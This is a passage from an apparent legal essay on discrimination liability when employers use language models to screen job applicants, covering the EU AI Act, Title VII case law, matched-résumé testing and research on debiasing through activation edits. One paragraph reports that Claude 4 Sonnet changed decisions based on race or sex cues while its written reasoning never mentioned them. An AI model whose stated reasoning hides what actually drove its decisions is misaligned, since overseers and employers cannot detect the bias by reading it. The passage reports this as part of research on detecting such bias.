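These rights all concern the applicant's own case. They may be enough to reveal direct discrimination, but to reveal indirect discrimination, she needs figures for groups.

One way to get them is for a union or campaign group to collect many people's answers. Suppose 150 applicants over 50 and 150 under 35 ask the same employer for their scores, and 30% of the older group and 45% of the younger one had reached the cut-off. The standard error of the gap is

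√(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/150 + 1/150)) ≈ 0.056

so the gap of 0.15 is about 2.7 standard errors. The employer would object that volunteers aren't typical of its applicants, and it could settle the point by producing the full figures. In *Meister*, a court could hold a refusal to disclose against the employer even though the applicant had no right to the information. A refusal should count for more when the law does entitle her to it.

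Under the amended AI Act, national equality bodies can obtain any documents that the Act requires companies to keep, if they need them for their work. They ask the supervising authority, which must get the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* failed to get Workday's bias tests, but an Irish or Dutch equality body could request the test reports in a vendor's technical file. An applicant can't make this request herself, so she depends on the equality body choosing to make it.

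A proposed directive on AI liability would have given claimants a more direct route. Under the Commission's 2022 draft, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence once a claimant had shown that her claim was plausible. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some cases the court would also have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of where this would help. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

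The equality directives already shift the burden of proof, so in a discrimination case the power to order disclosure would have mattered more than the presumptions. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software from December 9, 2026, doesn't fill the gap because it doesn't compensate for discrimination alone.

### Whether compliance protects the deployer

An employer may still have discriminated even if both it and its vendor followed the AI Act. The Act requires a lot of work on bias, but it leaves equality law in place and sets no acceptable level of disparity. Once official standards exist, a provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Unlike the presumption in Colorado's 2024 act, this one does not concern whether anyone suffered discrimination.

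An outside body usually won't have checked a hiring or credit tool. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an independent assessment, so vendors of hiring and credit tools certify their own compliance. Even when a tool isn't high-risk, employers need to consider discrimination separately, as Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* advises.

The technical file will still be relevant when an employer has to justify a disparity. If it shows that the vendor tested three prompts against job performance and chose the one with the smallest disparity among those that worked equally well, it is good evidence that the employer's practice was necessary. Few employers could produce that evidence themselves. If the file instead shows that applicants over 50 passed at 70% of the rate for younger ones and that the vendor accepted this without trying alternatives,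 it helps the applicant.

Even a good file describes the vendor's test applicants rather than the employer's applicants, so a court should give it less weight if the employer's own figures differ from it.

The Act's approach is nearly the opposite of a US-style bias audit such as New York's:

| | New York bias audit | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent auditor | Provider |
| Measure | Impact ratio | Provider's choice |
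| Traits | Race and sex | All that EU discrimination law protects |
| Timing | Every year | Throughout the system's life |
| Results | On the employer's website | In a file that authorities can request |

New York's method produces figures that outsiders can compare, though the figures can miss a large disparity. Under the AI Act, a conscientious provider would examine age and disability and look for the cause of a gap, but a careless one could choose an easy test, and applicants wouldn't see the file. Applicants may see some of the results, because providers must enter their high-risk systems in a public EU database, along with the instructions for use. Those instructions must describe how the system performs for particular groups "when appropriate", which vendors will decide for themselves, at least at first.

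## Training a model against bias: protection or exposure

When an employer or vendor finds a disparity in a screening tool, fixing it can itself be discrimination under US law, because Title VII forbids employers to favour women or Black applicants as well as to disfavour them. Whether a fix is lawful depends largely on what it does to individual applicants and whether the employer makes it before or after it has their results.

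"Training against bias" can refer to several measures. A developer can train a model to refuse openly biased requests. An employer can remove names and other signs of a protected trait from résumés, or leave them in and instruct the model to ignore them. A developer or vendor can also alter the model or its scores.

### Whether the measures change decisions

Refusal has the least effect on ordinary hiring, because a model has no reason to refuse a request to rank dispatchers. The ranking may still contain a preference that comes from the same alignment training as the refusals. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, part of the preference was extra credit for the same qualifications. For candidates with average qualifications, this extra credit raised the odds of selection by about 15% for women, 6% for Black candidates and 4% for disabled candidates.

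Hiding names removes only one cue to race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, even when instructed to avoid bias. A college also signals prestige and region, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, so race probably explains much of it. Masking names does even less to reduce a disparity that comes from work histories or degrees. Anzenberg and colleagues masked every name and still found low impact ratios.

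Instructions to ignore race and sex work well in simple tests but badly in realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a bare screening prompt, matched candidates fared almost equally. The researchers then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but deleting it made little difference.

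The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer would not have found the bias by reading the models' written reasoning. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the cue to race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either trait.

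Editing the model's internals worked better. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for text about Black and white people, and for text about men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differed. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint along that direction:

new activation = old activation − (old position − midpoint) × direction

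If text about Black people averages 3 along this direction and text about white people averages 1, the edit puts every applicant at 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In the four open models that Karvonen and Marks edited, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by less than half a point for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. Nguyen and Tan (2025), whom Karvonen and Marks cite, removed only about half of the bias with a similar method on two smaller models, and the correction carried over poorly to new prompts.

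An employer that rents a closed model such as GPT-4o can't make this edit because it has no access to the activations. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two races and two sexes, so their results don't cover age or disability.

The edit makes a model treat matched candidates alike, but it does not necessarily make groups pass at equal rates. Suppose a model's preference for Black candidates had offset the lower scores it gave their work histories. Removing the preference would lower their pass rate. This would strengthen the employer's defense against a disparate treatment claim by a white applicant but weaken its defense against a disparate impact claim by a Black applicant.

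Developers can also change these preferences through training, perhaps unintentionally. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, but Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's later GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points and that GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. They suggest that alignment training overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they could not observe how OpenAI trained the models.

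### What good faith is worth

Removing names, telling the model to ignore race and testing the results are all evidence that an employer had no discriminatory motive. These precautions can also be evidence of care, as testing is under California's regulations.

Good faith can also protect an employer from punitive damages. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court explained that Title VII allows these damages only for intentional discrimination "with malice or with reckless indifference" to the victim's rights. An employer does not owe them for a manager's discriminatory decision that went against its own good-faith efforts to obey the law. The Court reasoned that a harsher rule would give employers less incentive to adopt antidiscrimination programmes. An employer whose model discriminates despite real precautions could make the same argument. An untested instruction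 in the prompt would be weak evidence of good faith, because such instructions fail easily.

*Kolstad* does not protect the employer from other remedies, and it is irrelevant to a disparate impact claim, which does not depend on intent and cannot lead to punitive damages. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(h), professionally developed ability tests are protected unless an employer designs, intends or uses them to discriminate. The Supreme Court concluded in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that if a test has a disparate impact and isn't job related, using it to exclude people is using it to discriminate, whatever the employer intended. A vendor therefore can't rely on that section to defend such a test.

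### A fair total and an unfair step

*Teal* also rejected a defence that would suit the maker of a corrected model. In 1978, a Connecticut state agency gave a written exam to 329 candidates for permanent supervisor posts. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the white ones, a ratio of 0.68. The agency had apparently chosen a low pass mark to reduce the disparity. It then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, using what an appeals court called an affirmative action programme. Four Black employees who had already done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the exam and sued.

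The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the favourable overall result was no defence. Title VII protects individuals, so an employer can't make up for excluding some Black employees by treating other Black employees well. The dissenters thought a claim based on group statistics should depend on the group's overall result.

Suppose an employer automatically rejects applicants without a college degree and then uses a model that favours Black candidates among the rest. Even if the final hires are balanced, a Black applicant without a degree can challenge the degree requirement.

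The issue is harder when one score contains both offsetting effects. The models that Törnberg tested rated people with Black names slightly more hireable and writers of African American English much less hireable. If the two effects cancelled out across an applicant pool, an applicant who lost an interview because of her dialect would cite *Teal*. The employer could reply that Connecticut's exam was a separate barrier, while a model's score is a single practice with no overall disparity. The 1991 Act's exception for inseparable elements, which usually helps plaintiffs, would then work against her. Her best answer is that rewriting the same applications in standard English isolates the dialect penalty. That should be enough, because it measures the effect even if nobody can find it in the model's weights.

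### When a preference becomes a claim

A model that favours women treats men differently because of their sex. Until 2025, courts in some parts of the country required a man who sued over this to show "background circumstances", meaning additional evidence that his employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Ends Heightened Evidentiary Hurdle for "Majority Group" Plaintiffs* (2025) counts five federal circuits that imposed a higher burden of this kind.

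Marlean Ames, a straight woman, lost her discrimination suit under that rule after Ohio's Department of Youth Services gave a promotion she wanted to a gay woman, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026). Men and white applicants now face the same standard as everyone else, though they still have to prove their cases. *Ames* concerned only disparate treatment, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that its reasoning extends to disparate impact.

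An employer probably can't defend a preference by saying it wanted a diverse workforce. The Office quotes a 2026 Third Circuit ruling that a diversity preference is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision. There is a narrow exception for voluntary affirmative action plans. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a plan that reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who were badly underrepresented in the jobs it led to. The plan was temporary, and no white worker lost a job because of it.

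The EEOC's guidelines on affirmative action plans told employers to analyse their own practices, find a reasonable basis for acting and then take reasonable action. Djuric (2026), in *US federal*, reports that the agency withdrew them in June 2026, saying that they conflicted with *Ames*. According to DirectEmployers, it did so without public comment, so a later commission could presumably restore them just as quickly. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* notes that *Weber* is still good law, though the Office of Legal Counsel doubts that it should be. A preference that a model picked up in training would fit *Weber* badly anyway, because nobody decided on it or set an end date, and it may operate even in jobs where most workers are already women.

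Title VII also bans adjusting test scores by group. In the 1980s, some public employment offices reported aptitude scores as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group, so two applicants with different raw scores could both appear at the 60th percentile. *Issues in Equity and Law* describes how the Labor and Justice Departments disagreed about whether this was lawful. Congress settled the matter in the 1991 Act. Section 2000e-2(l) prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs, or "otherwise alter[ing] the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

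The Act doesn't define "test", but a score that decides who gets an interview works like one. If a court agrees, an employer that adds three points to every woman's score is breaking the law. A vendor that retrains the model until women score three points higher could argue that there was never an original score to adjust. That is formally true, but if courts accepted it, any employer could avoid the ban on adjusting scores by moving the adjustment into the training.

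The edit that Karvonen and Marks tested is easier to defend because, although they used group data to find the direction, the same formula applies to every applicant. An opponent could object that the edit moves Black and white applicants in opposite directions, but deleting names from résumés does the same if the model reacts to names, and nobody would call that adjusting scores by race.

### An employer that did not know

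Most employers that use a general-purpose model probably don't know whether it favors applicants of one sex. If the model gives a man a lower score because he is a man, it isn't clear that an employer who doesn't know this rejects him "because of" his sex.

There is a good argument that they do. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether changing the employee's sex would have changed the employer's choice, which is what a matched-application test measures. The Court also gave the example of an application form with one box for anyone who is Black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box discriminates, even if it never learns which of the two an applicant is. The Office of Legal Counsel describes Title VII as a law about motives, but it cites a case that treats "because of" as a matter of causation.

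But the employer in that example chose the rule, whereas an employer using a language model may have told it to do the opposite. Courts in disparate treatment cases look for a discriminatory motive, and software has none. They can hold an employer responsible for a biased supervisor who misled an innocent decision-maker, as in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), but that theory also requires a biased person. An employer that didn't know its model was discriminating will probably defeat a disparate treatment claim.

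An employer's position gets worse once it learns from a matched test that its tool used sex to decide. Judge Lin's distinction in *Mobley* between knowing about unequal effects and intending them would then help the employer less, because the test shows more than unequal effects. An employer that keeps the tool after reading such a result has come much closer to choosing to decide by sex, and its indifference could also support punitive damages.

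### Men at 20%, women at 22.6%

Suppose a bank's model screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are equally qualified on average. It passes 200 of the men and 226 of the women, a gap roughly equal to the average preference that Wang and colleagues found. The impact ratio for men is 0.20 / 0.226 = 0.88, so the tool meets the four-fifths rule. The gap of 0.026 is about 1.4 times its standard error of 0.018, which chance could easily explain. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and the same pass rates, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors.

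Now suppose the bank runs the 1,000 men's résumés again under women's names. Of the men it had rejected, 35 now pass, and 9 who had passed now fail. The other 956 results don't change and carry no information about the preference, so the calculation uses only the 44 that do:

(35 − 9) / √(35 + 9) ≈ 3.9

The matched test compares versions of the same résumé, so differences between applicants don't affect the result. It therefore detects a preference that the pass rates are too noisy to show.

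| Evidence | 1,000 of each sex | 10,000 of each sex |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio for men | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap in pass rates, in standard errors | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Matched test, in standard errors | 3.9 | 12.4 |

If the women had been better qualified, the pass rates could have been the same without any preference, and the matched test would have shown none.

A rejected man has little basis for a disparate impact claim if there were 1,000 applicants of each sex. With 10,000 of each, the gap is statistically significant, and the bank would struggle to explain why the job requires a preference for women's names. A court that also considers the size of the gap might still decide that a ratio of 0.88 is too close to equal to support the claim.

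The matched test supports a disparate treatment claim at either size, if the man can overcome the problem of motive. But 765 of the 800 rejected men would have failed under a woman's name too. Under the 1991 Act, if the bank proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, a court can order it to stop and to pay legal fees, but can't award damages or a job. The other 35 men, whose results changed with the name, have much stronger claims.

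### Corrections before and after the results

The bank can switch to a model without the preference before its next vacancy. No applicant has a result to lose at that point, so the bank doesn't need the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* requires for discarding results. Once applicants have results, the bank probably does need it, since the Second Circuit has applied *Ricci*'s reasoning to sex as well as race, as the Office of Legal Counsel notes.

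Suppose the bank has already invited the 226 women to interviews when it discovers the preference. It screens everyone again with a corrected model, and 20 of the women no longer pass. Those 20 resemble the New Haven firefighters, but the bank has a better reason than New Haven had for discarding the first results, because it has evidence that its tool used sex. The bank could avoid most of the dispute by interviewing everyone who passes under either version.

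Scholars disagree about how far *Ricci* reaches. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues warn that correcting an algorithm's results afterwards could raise the same problem as New Haven's decision, and they recommend building fairness in from the start. Pauline Kim replied that year in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that employers may still audit an algorithm and change it for future applicants. Richard Primus had earlier suggested that *Ricci* may depend on its having visible victims, the particular firefighters who lost promotions. On that reading, changing a model before anyone applies is fairly safe.

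The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much broader view, that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that view, an employer that compared two prompts and chose the one with the smaller racial disparity would be at risk. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, under which an employer can be liable for refusing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The Office's view has more force against a vendor that keeps adjusting a model until every group passes at the same rate, because the vendor is pursuing a numerical target and may be cancelling out real differences in qualifications.

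| Correction | Before anyone applies | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from using race or sex | Safest | Defensible with a matched test |
| Choose the prompt with the smaller disparity | Probably lawful, though the Justice Department may disagree | Needs *Ricci*'s strong basis |
| Train the model to favour a group | Disparate treatment, unless *Weber* covers it | Same, and may also be score adjustment |
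| Add points by group | Prohibited | Prohibited |

### Positive action in the EU

EU law leaves more room for deliberate preferences. The equality directives let member states take "positive action", meaning measures to prevent or make up for disadvantages linked to a protected trait. The Court of Justice has limited such measures in hiring and promotion. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a Bremen rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar German rule because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could put a less qualified candidate first.

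A model with a general preference for women would fail these tests. No measure authorises the preference, it applies whether or not women are underrepresented, and nobody considers reasons specific to the male candidate. It could also put a woman ahead of a man with slightly more experience. A European employer that wants to use positive action would do better to have a person apply it to candidates who are otherwise equal.

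An employer that doesn't know its model is biased faces more legal risk in Europe than in the US, because European law doesn't require a motive for direct discrimination. If the bank were in Dublin, its matched test would probably be enough to shift the burden of proof to the bank, which would find it very hard to show that sex played no part.

### Whether testing creates harmful evidence

The bank's lawyers might advise against running the matched test, because a result of 3.9 standard errors is better evidence than a rejected man could produce without access to the tool.

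Legal privilege reduces this risk, and Workday has used it to keep its bias tests confidential. But privilege protects the lawyers' communications and the tests they direct, not the underlying facts. A plaintiff could still obtain the bank's pass rates, and a court might let her expert run a new matched test. If the bank cites its own tests to prove good faith, for example to avoid punitive damages under *Kolstad*, it will normally have to disclose the results.

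Not testing a model can help an employer argue that it had no discriminatory motive, but it is no defence to a disparate impact claim. The employer may then learn of the problem only from a plaintiff's expert, after applicants have their results, when correcting it is riskiest. Testing is the better choice for most employers, provided they are willing to act on what they find. An employer that finds a preference in its model and keeps using the same model for a year is worse off than if it had never tested.

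Before using the model on real applicants, a sensible employer would have its lawyers direct the first tests and would correct any problem they find. It would then keep ordinary monitoring records that it is prepared to show a court. The tests should use the full prompt the employer intends to use, including the company description and any instruction to accept only the top candidates.
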